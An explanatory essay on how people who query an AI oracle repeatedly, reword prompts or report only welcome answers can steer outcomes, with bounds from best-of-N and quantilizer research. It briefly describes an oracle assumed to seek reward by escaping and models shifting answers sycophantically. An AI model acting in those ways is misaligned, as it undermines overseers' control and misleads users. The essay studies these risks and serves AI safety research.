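# Selection effects when people query an oracle repeatedly and keep the answers they like

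## Oracles, and why answering questions is thought safer than acting

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. Supporters of the idea consider such a system safer than one that acts, because it pursues no goal through its answers. But the people who consult it do have goals, and they can ask the same question again, reword it, or pass on only the answers they like. These habits change what other people come to believe and do, a kind of distortion that statisticians call a selection effect.

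An early recorded case comes from Delphi, the Greek sanctuary where a priestess gave answers in the name of the god Apollo. In 480 BC, or perhaps the year before, the Athenians sent envoys there as a Persian invasion approached. According to *The History of Herodotus*, the priestess, Aristonike, told them to flee because fire and war would destroy their city. The envoys despaired. Timon, a leading citizen of Delphi, advised them to take suppliants' boughs and consult the oracle again. They asked for "some better oracle about our native land" and said they would stay in the sanctuary until they died if they didn't get one. This time the priestess foretold that the rest of Attica would fall but that Zeus would leave the Athenians one defence, a "wooden wall" in A. D. Godley's translation. The envoys thought this answer milder, wrote it down and took it home.

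The selection continued in Athens, where some older men took the wall to be the thorn hedge that had once fenced the Acropolis. Others thought it meant the fleet, but the prophecy ended with a warning that Salamis, an island off the Attic coast, would cause "sons of women to perish". The interpreters of oracles thought this predicted a defeat at sea and advised the Athenians to leave Attica altogether. Themistocles, a rising politician, replied that the god would have called the island merciless, not divine, if he had meant that Athenians would die. The Athenians preferred his reading, fought at Salamis and won.

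Herodotus does not report that the envoys hid the first prophecy, and the second also told the Athenians to retreat before the invading army. But the envoys controlled when to stop asking, and they would presumably have gone home with the first answer if it had pleased them. The victory is very weak evidence that their method works, because it was a single success and the prophecy was vague enough to fit a hedge, a fleet and an evacuation.

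### Answering and acting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle" for an AI system, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong. His book *Superintelligence*, as summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), compares the oracle with two kinds of AI that act. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a "sovereign" acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-term. Narrow oracles already exist, and Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator.

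A hospital that wants shorter queues could ask an oracle to predict how long patients would wait under each of two timetables. The staff could then adopt one, ignore both or telephone another hospital first. An AI agent with the same knowledge and access to the booking system would move the appointments itself. With the oracle, the staff have a chance to catch a wrong prediction before any patient turns up on the wrong day.

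The difference between an oracle and a system that acts is smaller than it looks. Bostrom observes that each kind of system can more or less emulate the others, and that people might misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended. Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has described the most direct way to turn an oracle into an agent. Someone asks the oracle how likely each possible action is to achieve a given goal, then takes the action with the highest probability. The oracle only answers questions, and the goal-seeking comes from whoever compares the answers and picks one.

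The case for oracles nevertheless rests on three claims, which are plausible enough to deserve a test:

1. An oracle has no goals, so it does not choose an answer for the sake of what the answer will bring about.
2. An oracle touches the world only through its answers, so nothing happens until somebody acts on one.
3. People can check each answer, or restrict what it may contain, before they rely on it.

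Researchers disagree about the first claim, that an oracle has no goals. Grace reproduces an old objection by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a powerful system needs goals even to decide how to think. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) drop the claim. They assume an oracle that would gain the most reward by escaping, and look for safety in the rules for rewarding it and in limits on the answers it can give. This dispute is about the machine, but a user can select among answers even when all three claims are true. If someone collects forty answers and shows a colleague one of them, the oracle may still have had no goal and done nothing but answer, and anybody could have checked the answer the colleague saw.

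The idea that answering questions is safer than acting has serious backing in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero to build what he calls a Scientist AI. In July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal safety argument for the system's core. This core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to the project. LawZero notes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the safety argument does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse. Asking again until the answer sounds right does not fit neatly within that exclusion, because the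 person asking may have no harmful purpose.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as an AI without memory or internal state. Bengio and colleagues consider statelessness a protection, because a scheme carried out over many queries would require somewhere to store the plan. But it also means that the predictor has no record of earlier questions, so it cannot distinguish the tenth request for a more convenient answer from the first.

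Most leading systems now do more than answer questions. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) traces the use of language models from question answering to assistants to general-purpose agents, and Bengio concedes in the 80,000 Hours interview that the world is demanding and building agents. Still, someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast or a second opinion, and gets back only text, is using it as an oracle during that exchange. This makes language models the best available systems for experiments on selection. They are imperfect stand-ins for an oracle because developers train them partly on human approval, which LawZero wants to avoid.

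### How a language model produces an answer

A language model starts from a prompt, which contains the question and any instructions and earlier conversation. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of any exact wording is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Different wordings can give the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. An oracle's answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to one fixed question.

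Suppose a model is asked whether a new bridge will open by June, and it answers "no" with probability 0.8 and "yes" with probability 0.2. Two people who ask separately will get different answers about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32), although nothing about the bridge, the model or the question has changed. The 0.2 is how often the model says "yes", not its forecast that the bridge will open. A model could instead reply "there is a 20% chance" every time, and then there would be nothing to gain by asking again. The Scientist AI would also give probabilities, though Bengio and colleagues allow it to reach some of them by averaging over a small random sample of explanations, so its answers could still vary a little.

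Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. At temperature T, the software in effect raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the bridge answer is a single token, the chance of "yes" is 20% at temperature 1, about 6% at temperature 0.5 and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so "yes" never appears.

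Raising the temperature adds little variety when one answer is already far more likely than the rest. If "no" has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, it still has about 97% at temperature 2. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a linguistics study that took 20 samples for each item, condition and temperature, the model's judgments stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2. Models also differ widely. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 at temperature 1 showed 72% of the variability found among human participants, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. How much a person can gain by asking again therefore depends heavily on the model and the question, and for some combinations of the two the gain is close to nothing.

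Studies that count differences in wording suggest far more variety, but they don't measure how often the verdict changes, which is what matters for selection. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the two small, older models tested produced a new text on almost every run at temperature 0.7. Two texts can differ in every sentence and still both advise against buying the house.

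Setting the temperature to zero should end the variation, but in practice it often doesn't. The same study found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs at temperature zero for one model and 9% for the other. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why commercial services vary even at this setting. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change a result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A service processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, and it affects the order of the arithmetic. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, singles out this changing load as the main finding. The blogger msuiche, in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, relays a result in which 1,000 identical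 requests to a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens.

Such tiny differences matter most for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change the steps that follow, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates, and the final answer may change too. Users often cannot set the temperature of these models. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, OpenAI's interface rejects a request that sets a reasoning model's temperature, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. So a person can get two different answers from such a system without doing anything to cause the difference.

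The distribution of answers is also specific to the exact prompt. In a demonstration of *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, adding a full stop to the prompt produced a text that had only 33% overlap with the original output, though random variation probably accounts for part of the difference.

### Chance results and p-values

Scientists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Data also vary by chance, and a researcher who dislikes a result can try again. To judge whether chance alone might explain a result, researchers usually use the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.

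A woman says she can predict coin tosses, then calls five in a row correctly. If she is only guessing, the probability of this is (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 0.03, which is the p-value. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below a threshold, most often 0.05. By that standard her result is significant, but four out of five would not be, because a guesser gets at least four right with probability 6/32, or about 0.19.

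If the woman was guessing, her significant result is a false positive, meaning that the test indicates an effect where there is none. The threshold limits how often this happens. Among people with no gift who each take one test, on average no more than 5 in 100 will pass at a threshold of 0.05, and about 3 in 100 will pass this one. The p-value is not the probability that she was guessing. Most people who saw her five correct calls would still bet on luck, and they would be right to, because they already had excellent reasons to doubt that anyone can predict a coin.

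The limit on false positives holds only if researchers run one test and count its result whatever it is. If 32 people each guess five coin tosses, on average one of them will get all five right. If the organiser presents only that person, the calculated p-value is still 1/32, but the audience learns nothing from it about whether anyone can predict tosses. P-hacking works in much the same way. Researchers try several analyses of data and report the one that gives the statistical result they want.

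## Resampling, prompt shopping and selective reporting

Someone who consults an oracle can collect several answers and choose among them as easily as a p-hacker chooses among results. Let x be a question, including its exact wording, its context and the model that receives it. The oracle's answer a is a draw from the answer distribution, D(a | x). The selector is the person, group or program that decides which answers to keep, use or pass on, and u(a) measures how much the selector likes answer a. The selector can like an answer for any reason, so u might be high for a forecast that saves money, a diagnosis that sounds mild or a proof that is correct.

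Selectors have three ways to favour the answers they like:

- Resampling means asking the same question again. The question x stays fixed, and the selector collects answers a₁, a₂, … from the same distribution.
- Prompt shopping means changing the wording, context or model until a wanted answer appears. Each attempt is a new question x₁, x₂, … with its own distribution, and the selector stops when u(a) is high enough.
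- Selective reporting means passing on some of the answers received and leaving out the rest, with u deciding which ones to pass on.

Resampling does no harm by itself. Someone who asks ten times and publishes all ten answers has measured the distribution. Resampling becomes a problem when u affects which answer is kept or when the asking stops. In best-of-N, the selector draws a fixed number of answers, N, and keeps the one with the highest u(a). The Athenian envoys at Delphi instead kept asking until they got an answer they would accept. Selective reporting doesn't require repetition. A company could ask an oracle ten different questions about its new drug, once each, and publish only the four flattering answers.

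### Steering

Steering means making an outcome more likely than it would be if people used the first answer to the first question. Let P(y | a) be the probability of an outcome y when people act on answer a. If they use the first answer to the first question, x₁, the probability of the outcome is

P₀(y) = Σₐ D(a | x₁) P(y | a).

Selection replaces D with Q(a), the probability that a is the answer people end up using:

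P₁(y) = Σₐ Q(a) P(y | a).

The selector steers towards y if P₁(y) is greater than P₀(y), and the difference is the amount of steering.

In the earlier bridge example, the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.2. Suppose the town council hires a ferry with probability 0.9 if it hears "no" and 0.1 if it hears "yes". If the council hears the oracle's first answer, the chance of a ferry is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Now suppose an official who dislikes the ferry asks once more whenever the first answer is "no", and reports the second answer instead. The council then hears "yes" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the chance of a ferry falls from 0.74 to about 0.61.

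This calculation assumes the council doesn't know about the repeat. If it did, it would probably trust the "yes" less, and P(y | a) would change. The definition also doesn't depend on the selector's motives, so a selector can steer people without meaning to. Steering can also help people, as when an editor keeps the most accurate of five answers and so leads them to better decisions.

### Sycophancy, manipulation and self-fulfilling prediction

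Welcome answers can also come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, set three conditions for it: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or preference; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the response less truthful, independent or complete. The cue is part of x, so sycophancy changes the answer distribution itself. For example, adding "I'm sure it will open" to the bridge question might raise the probability of "yes". Resampling doesn't change the distribution, and a program can ask forty times without hinting to the model which answer it will keep.

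The difference is less clear within a single conversation. If the user replies "Are you sure?" and the model changes its answer without new evidence, Li and colleagues count this as a form of sycophancy. It is also prompt shopping, which succeeds here because the model is sycophantic. It isn't resampling, because the first answer and the user's doubt are now part of the context. To resample, the user would have to repeat the original wording in a new conversation.

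Manipulation requires someone or something that chooses words for their effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) attribute intent to an AI system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An oracle without goals does not choose its answers for their effect, so if an official hides the unwelcome ones to sway the council, the official is the manipulator.

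In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, about 10,000 people gave their opinion on a question of policy, finance or health, then either talked to a model that argued for one side or read a fixed set of information cards. The researchers had picked cards that favoured one option, so the comparison group also received a selective report. The comparison therefore estimates what a persuasive conversation adds to a selective report, but it can't isolate the effect of the selection.

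A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted. Predictions can also defeat themselves. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route is no longer the fastest.

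*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a modest effect of this kind in an experiment with 201 people. Box A always held a dollar. Box B held three dollars if a supposed AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The system made the same prediction for each participant in all five rounds, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as participants adapted. The rise came from the group for whom it always predicted "both". These people found box B empty every time, so they may just have learned to take both boxes for the dollar. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy didn't rise, which fits that explanation.

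Selection doesn't need any such feedback, since what the official tells the council doesn't affect whether the bridge opens. But selection and feedback can combine. If a forecast of either a rise or a fall in the stock market would come true once published, and the oracle's answers vary, a shareholder can resample until the oracle predicts a rise and publish that forecast. Rubi and Johannes would like an oracle to ignore the consequences of its predictions, so that it doesn't pick between possible futures, but the shareholder could still pick one by choosing which forecast to publish.

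Repeated questions can also undermine a design that Rubi and Johannes discuss, in which developers train the oracle only on predictions that stayed hidden until the event was over. Operators who wanted to know a hidden answer would ask again, perhaps in other words, and the answer they read could then influence the event.

### Majority votes and reliable checks

In majority voting, a program asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. With three draws on the bridge question, "yes" wins with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, about half the 0.2 chance on a single draw. This is steering by the definition above, but it moves the result towards the oracle's most frequent answer no matter who runs the vote, so the official who dislikes the ferry gets no advantage over the ferry's owner. The official regains the advantage by watching the tally and choosing when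 to stop.

A reliable check makes a bigger difference. A mathematician might draw 10,000 attempted proofs from a language model and keep one accepted by a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal proof. This is best-of-N, with u(a) equal to 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for any other. If the checker is sound, the proof is valid however many attempts failed, so readers don't need to know the number. The check covers only the proof, though. If the mathematician tried twenty formal versions of a vague conjecture and announced the one that turned out to be provable, readers would want to know about the other nineteen.

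### Hard cases

Around 401 BC, a friend invited Xenophon, an Athenian follower of Socrates, to join the Persian prince Cyrus on an expedition. Socrates suspected that friendship with Cyrus would get Xenophon into trouble at home, because people thought Cyrus had helped Sparta against Athens. He advised Xenophon to consult the oracle at Delphi. In *Anabasis*, Xenophon writes that he asked Apollo which gods to sacrifice to for a successful journey and a safe return, and Apollo told him. Socrates criticized him for not first asking whether to go, but said he must now do as the god had directed.

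Xenophon's case fits none of the three forms. He asked once, received one answer and told Socrates about it, so both knew there was nothing else to report. He didn't steer either, because he used the first answer to the first question. Yet no list of gods could have told him to stay at home. He chose the question before he heard any answer, apparently because the answer could not interfere with his plan. His motive is open to dispute. Dorion, in *The Reception and Interpretation of Xenophon's Discussion with Socrates in the Anabasis*, writes that Xenophon seems "at first glance" to want to get around both Socrates and the oracle, but finds very different interpretations among ancient writers.

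The definition of steering could be widened to cover Xenophon's case, but then every case would need a "proper" question for comparison, and people would argue about what it was. The narrow definition is easier to apply, but it relies on counting answers, which will never expose a loaded question. Socrates noticed the problem with Xenophon's question because he heard what Xenophon had asked.

Rewording a question can be innocent. Suppose a user asks how long a visa takes, meaning how long the embassy needs to issue it, and the oracle replies that the visa lasts 90 days. The user rewords the question and keeps the second answer. The user saw both answers and chose one, but chose it because it addressed the intended question, so this isn't prompt shopping. A good test is whether the user would have reworded just as readily after a welcome answer. Honest people can fail this test, since they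 have more reason to look for an ambiguity when they dislike the answer.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes exploratory prompting, which probes a model to discover new behaviour, from prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to confirm a hypothesis. A user could likewise explore wordings until the question is clear, then settle on one before treating the answer as evidence.

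People can shop for an answer by asking several models. Suppose a patient asks five models about a knee operation, and two recommend the operation while three advise physiotherapy. If the patient shows the surgeon all five answers, the surgeon has more information. A patient who dreads surgery might instead stop at the first model that advises physiotherapy, which is prompt shopping, or consult all five and show the surgeon only the three answers that advise it, which is selective reporting. The patient selects the answers and may be the only person who knows how many models were consulted, since the surgeon can't tell from the printouts.

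Selection can also happen when nobody asks twice. Suppose a thousand people each ask a chatbot the same question once, and 1 answer in 500 is bizarre. The chance that at least one person gets a bizarre answer is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. That person posts it, others share it, and a recommendation algorithm shows it to millions. Together, the crowd and the algorithm select answers for how striking they are, and nobody knows how many dull ones went unshared. The group has reported selectively even though no member has concealed anything. The public sees much the same thing as if one person had asked a thousand times and posted the strangest reply.

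### Prompt-hacking and p-hacking

Scientists now use language models to analyse data, so prompt shopping can produce false findings. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, imagine a researcher who wants to show that an intervention makes people eat less. The researcher asks a model to judge this from participants' food diaries, and the first prompt yields no effect. After rewording the instructions, changing the output format and adjusting the temperature, the researcher gets a significant result and reports only that result.

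In *Prompt-Hacking* (2025), Kosch and Feger define prompt-hacking as tweaking prompts to get desirable outputs and compare it with p-hacking, a comparison they had sketched in *Risk or Chance?* (2024). In both practices, researchers adjust their choices until the result suits them, and readers may never hear about the failures. In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Morris applies the term to AI research itself and stresses that people may do it without realising. Morris's examples include leaving failed prompts out of a paper and not checking whether a successful prompt still works after a small change, on another model or on a second run. Kosch and Feger go further and advise researchers to avoid language models for most data analysis.

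The comparison is helpful but loose in several places. Kosch and Feger conflate the model's faults with the user's selection of answers when they argue that p-hackers misuse neutral techniques, whereas language models are not impartial to begin with. A biased model misleads even a researcher who asks only once, and a better model would not stop researchers from selecting the answers they like.

They also write that researchers can uncover p-hacking "through reproducible means", unlike the faults of language models. But rerunning a p-hacked analysis on the same data gives the same p-value, so exposing it usually takes fresh data or a record of the analyses the researcher left out. Thomas and colleagues point out that a selected prompt can look reproducible in the same way. Prompt selection may even be easier to check, because a sceptic with access to the same model and data can try other prompts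 in an afternoon.

Kosch and Feger modelled their term "PARKing" (prompt adjustments to reach known outcomes) on HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). But a researcher who HARKs changes the hypothesis to fit the results. PARKing is closer to p-hacking, because the researcher keeps the hypothesis and adjusts the prompt until the results fit it.

Answers to everyday questions also have no equivalent of a p-value. A statistician can calculate how much a given number of extra tests raises the false positive rate, but a chatbot's advice to buy a house comes with no such figure. Without some knowledge of D(a | x), nobody can tell how easily a determined buyer could have obtained that advice.

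In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) draw a more basic distinction between p-hacking, which manipulates the analysis of data, and "LLM hacking", which shapes the data themselves through the labels a model gives to texts. One study can suffer from both. Their term is also broader than prompt shopping, because it covers any reasonable choice of model, prompt or settings that leads to a wrong conclusion, even if the researcher made that choice only once and in good faith.

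Baumann and colleagues define the risk of LLM hacking as the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives a wrong conclusion. Deliberate hacking is feasible if even one of these configurations gives the wrong conclusion the researcher wants. If 5 out of 100 reasonable prompts reliably produce that conclusion, an honest researcher who picks a prompt at random has a 5% chance of reaching it, while a prompt shopper who tries all 100 is certain to reach it.

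## How far selection can move an outcome

Someone who keeps asking the same question needs luck to get a wanted answer, and a short calculation gives the odds. Suppose the oracle gives that answer with probability p on each draw and the draws are independent. The chance of missing it once is 1 − p, and the chance of missing it N times in a row is (1 − p)^N. The chance of getting it at least once is therefore

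1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an answer has a probability p of 0.1% each time and someone asks N = 100 times, the chance of getting it at least once is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. A quicker estimate is Np, here 10%. It is never too low, because it counts a series of questions once for each time the answer appears. The estimate is close while Np is small and useless once Np passes 1. The actual chance is 63% after 1,000 questions and 95% after 3,000. Repeated asking also raises the chance of getting answers that a developer meant the oracle to withhold.

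A selector can pass on only an answer that has appeared. So the probability that people end up using answer a, which the definition of steering calls Q(a), is at most N times D(a | x). Multiplying each side by P(y | a) and adding up over all answers gives

P₁(y) ≤ N × P₀(y).

With N draws, a selector can make any outcome at most N times as likely, regardless of the selector's preferences or method of choosing. If a bank's first forecast has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a panic, a selector with 100 draws can raise that chance to at most one in 10,000. Like the ferry calculation, this assumes that people don't know about the selection.

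This limit is reassuring only for rare outcomes. If an outcome already has a 50% chance, even a factor of two allows it to become certain. Selection can also make a common answer much less likely. Suppose 99% of an oracle's descriptions of a house mention the damp cellar. A seller who draws 100 descriptions, looking for one that omits the cellar, has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The buyer's chance of reading about the damp falls from 99% to 37%, even though a description that omits it has become only 63 times as likely.

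For common outcomes, a limit in percentage points is more useful. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds the total variation distance between best-of-N answers and single draws, which is the largest rise in the probability of any event. The rise is at most 25 percentage points for two draws, 70 for ten and 94.5 for a hundred. The official who asked about the bridge a second time after hearing "no" raised the chance of "yes" by 16 points.

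### The distribution after best-of-N

For best-of-N, the probability of each answer has an exact formula. Let F(a) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the chance that it scores lower. If no two answers have the same score, a wins when all N draws score no higher than a but not all of them score lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, therefore give its probability as F(a)^N − F⁻(a)^N. One of their examples is a model with three possible answers, whose probabilities from least to most liked are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The formula gives these results:

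| Draws | Least liked | Middle | Most liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 35% | 65% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The middle answer becomes more likely with a second draw, then less likely as the most liked answer turns up more often. With 50 draws, selection can make an answer at most 50 times as likely, but the most liked answer can't become more than ten times as likely because it started at 10%.

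Researchers often summarise such a change in one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer, they divide its probability after selection by its probability before, and take the natural logarithm. They then average the results, weighting each answer by its probability after selection. A divergence of zero means that selection changed nothing. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

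ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The first term, ln N, would be the divergence if every selected answer became N times as likely. The second term, which is close to 1 when N is large, is subtracted because only answers at the very top become that much more likely. The best of 100 draws usually falls near the top 1% of possible answers, and an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 100 × 0.99^99, or about 37, times as likely. The formula gives nearly the same result, since ln 100 − 0.99 is about 3.62, which corresponds to a typical factor of 37.

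If v is an answer's rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), keeping the best of N answers multiplies that answer's probability by N × v^(N−1). The logarithm of this factor is ln N + (N − 1) ln v. The average of ln v among best-of-N answers is −1/N, so the average logarithm is ln N − (N − 1)/N, where (N − 1)/N is the discount.

Earlier papers on language models treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. In their simplest counterexample, there are two equally likely answers, so the preferred answer can at most double in probability, however often the selector asks. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, whereas the formula gives 5.9 at 1,000 draws. They also tested a Gemma model on real prompts. For "What is the capital of France?", where one answer dominates, the formula was far too high even at about 20 draws. The formula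 is accurate when every possible answer is so unlikely that draws seldom repeat. Mroueh extended the upper limit to cases with tied scores and infinitely many possible answers.

Mroueh also gives an upper limit on how much selection can raise the average score, though a higher score need not mean a truer answer. If the tails of the scores are no heavier than those of a bell curve, the gain from N draws is at most √(2 × (ln N − (N − 1)/N)) standard deviations. This comes to 2.7 for 100 draws and 4.1 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many draws raise the limit by only about half. The gain can be larger when the tails are heavier, with a few answers scoring far above the rest.

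### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed building a limit of this kind into AI systems. Taylor was concerned about systems that maximise a stated goal and ignore everything else, such as one that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

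A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth of a base distribution of actions, ranked by a utility function. Each action in that tenth becomes ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and the others are never chosen. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if the utility function doesn't include that harm. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is 100 times.

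Best-of-10 has the same maximum factor as a 0.1-quantilizer but is less reliable, because all ten draws miss the top tenth with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. Someone who keeps asking until an answer from the top tenth appears never misses, and behaves exactly like a 0.1-quantilizer. If one prophecy in ten had been acceptable to the envoys at Delphi, they would have needed ten consultations on average. In general, if a fraction w of the answers is acceptable, this method takes 1/w draws on average and makes each acceptable answer 1/w times as likely, so the limit depends on how picky the selector is rather than on a fixed N.

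*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates two more of Taylor's results. No other strategy has a better guarantee against hidden costs than a quantilizer, because the whole cost might come from whichever action a strategy favours too heavily. Among strategies that stay within a given maximum factor, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility.

Carey also explains that the guarantee can fail when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose one in a thousand of an oracle's drug recommendations unexpectedly saves 1,000 lives and another one in a thousand kills 1,000 people. The average hidden effect is zero, so a limit of ten times the average is also zero. But selection could favour the lethal recommendations and drop the life-saving ones. Although the limit on probabilities still holds, turning it into a limit on harm requires counting the harms without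 subtracting the benefits.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers making a rough quantilizer by drawing many outputs from a language model and keeping the best one. Jermyn doubts that this is worthwhile, because selection makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more capable, and it takes a lot of computation for the benefit it gives.

The effect of selection is easiest to see in bits. A factor of two is one bit, and a factor of N is log₂ N bits. A hundred draws are therefore worth at most 6.6 bits, a thousand about 10, and a million about 20. Each further bit requires doubling the total number of draws.

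### Selecting at every step

Selection takes far fewer queries when it is done in stages. Suppose a consultant uses an oracle to write a ten-part report. For each part, the consultant draws eight versions, keeps the most optimistic and asks the oracle to continue from there, which takes 80 queries in all. Each step can make a given continuation up to eight times as likely. The probability of the whole report is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it, so selection can make a given report up to 8^10 times as likely. That is a factor of about a billion, or 30 bits. If the consultant instead spent the 80 queries on eight complete reports and kept the most optimistic one, the limit would be a factor of 8, or three bits.

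Selecting step by step works only if the selector can recognise progress at each step. A thief opening a safe with ten dials, each with eight positions, needs at most 80 tries if every dial clicks at the right position. If the dials are silent, there are about a billion combinations to search. The consultant can recognise progress because a rosy paragraph is rosy whatever follows it. A mathematician looking for a proof often can't, because a promising third step may lead nowhere.

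Selecting from eight draws for each of ten parts can make a particular report at most about a billion times as likely, and the actual gain is usually smaller. Suppose the wanted version of each part has a probability of 1/8. A single attempt at the whole report then succeeds about once in a billion tries. With eight draws per part, the consultant finds the wanted version of any one part with probability 1 − (7/8)^8, or 65.6%, and of all ten with probability 1.5%, which is about 16 million times the chance from a single attempt. A consultant who keeps asking for each part until the right version appears is certain to succeed and needs only 80 queries on average.

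Beirami and colleagues prove a matching result for a model that writes in blocks, with selection after each one. The limit on divergence for the whole text is the limit for a single block multiplied by the expected number of blocks. The limit is therefore 12.0 for ten rounds of best-of-8, compared with 3.4 for a single best-of-80.

The same multiplication applies to quantilizers. A 0.1-quantilizer that acts ten times in a row could make some sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A limit on each answer therefore protects weakly if the answers build on one another.

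### Changing the question

The factor of N compares the selected answers with what the original question would have produced. Prompt shopping changes the question, so that comparison no longer gives a limit. If N wordings give the wanted answer with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the chance of seeing it at least once is at most their sum,

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

Nearly all of this effect may come from one wording. Suppose nine wordings each give the desired answer with probability 0.1%, and a tenth gives it with probability 60%. Trying each wording once produces the answer at least once about 60% of the time, while trying the first wording ten times does so about 1% of the time. Someone who guesses the tenth wording straight away is 600 times as likely to get the answer in one query as someone who uses any of the others.

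In the extreme case, someone asks the oracle to write a sentence saying that the bridge will open by June. Hardly anyone would mistake the reply for a forecast. Many requests, such as asking for the strongest reasons to expect a June opening, fall between that one and a neutral question. Jermyn gives the example of a prompt that tells a language model to write as an extremely capable person. This shifts the base distribution towards more powerful plans, and Jermyn notes that it raises the odds of bad outcomes before anyone selects among the outputs.

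A fixed list of wordings restores the limit. If the shopper may try each of N listed wordings once, the sum equals N times the average probability across the list, so the wanted answer is at most N times as likely as it would be with a wording picked at random from the list. In the example, the average is about 6%, so the upper bound is just over 60%. The protection depends on the list, because whoever writes it can include the tenth wording.

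### When asking again gains less

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes independent draws. If the answers tend to agree with one another, the selector gains less.

Suppose a company runs one of 50 versions of its oracle each day, chosen at random. Only one version ever gives the wanted answer, and it does so 5% of the time, so p is 0.1% overall. Someone who asks once a day for 100 days has the usual 9.5% chance of success. Someone who asks 100 times in one afternoon has only about a 2% chance, because on most days the right version isn't running. Asking several models may also help less than expected if they learned the same mistakes from the same data.

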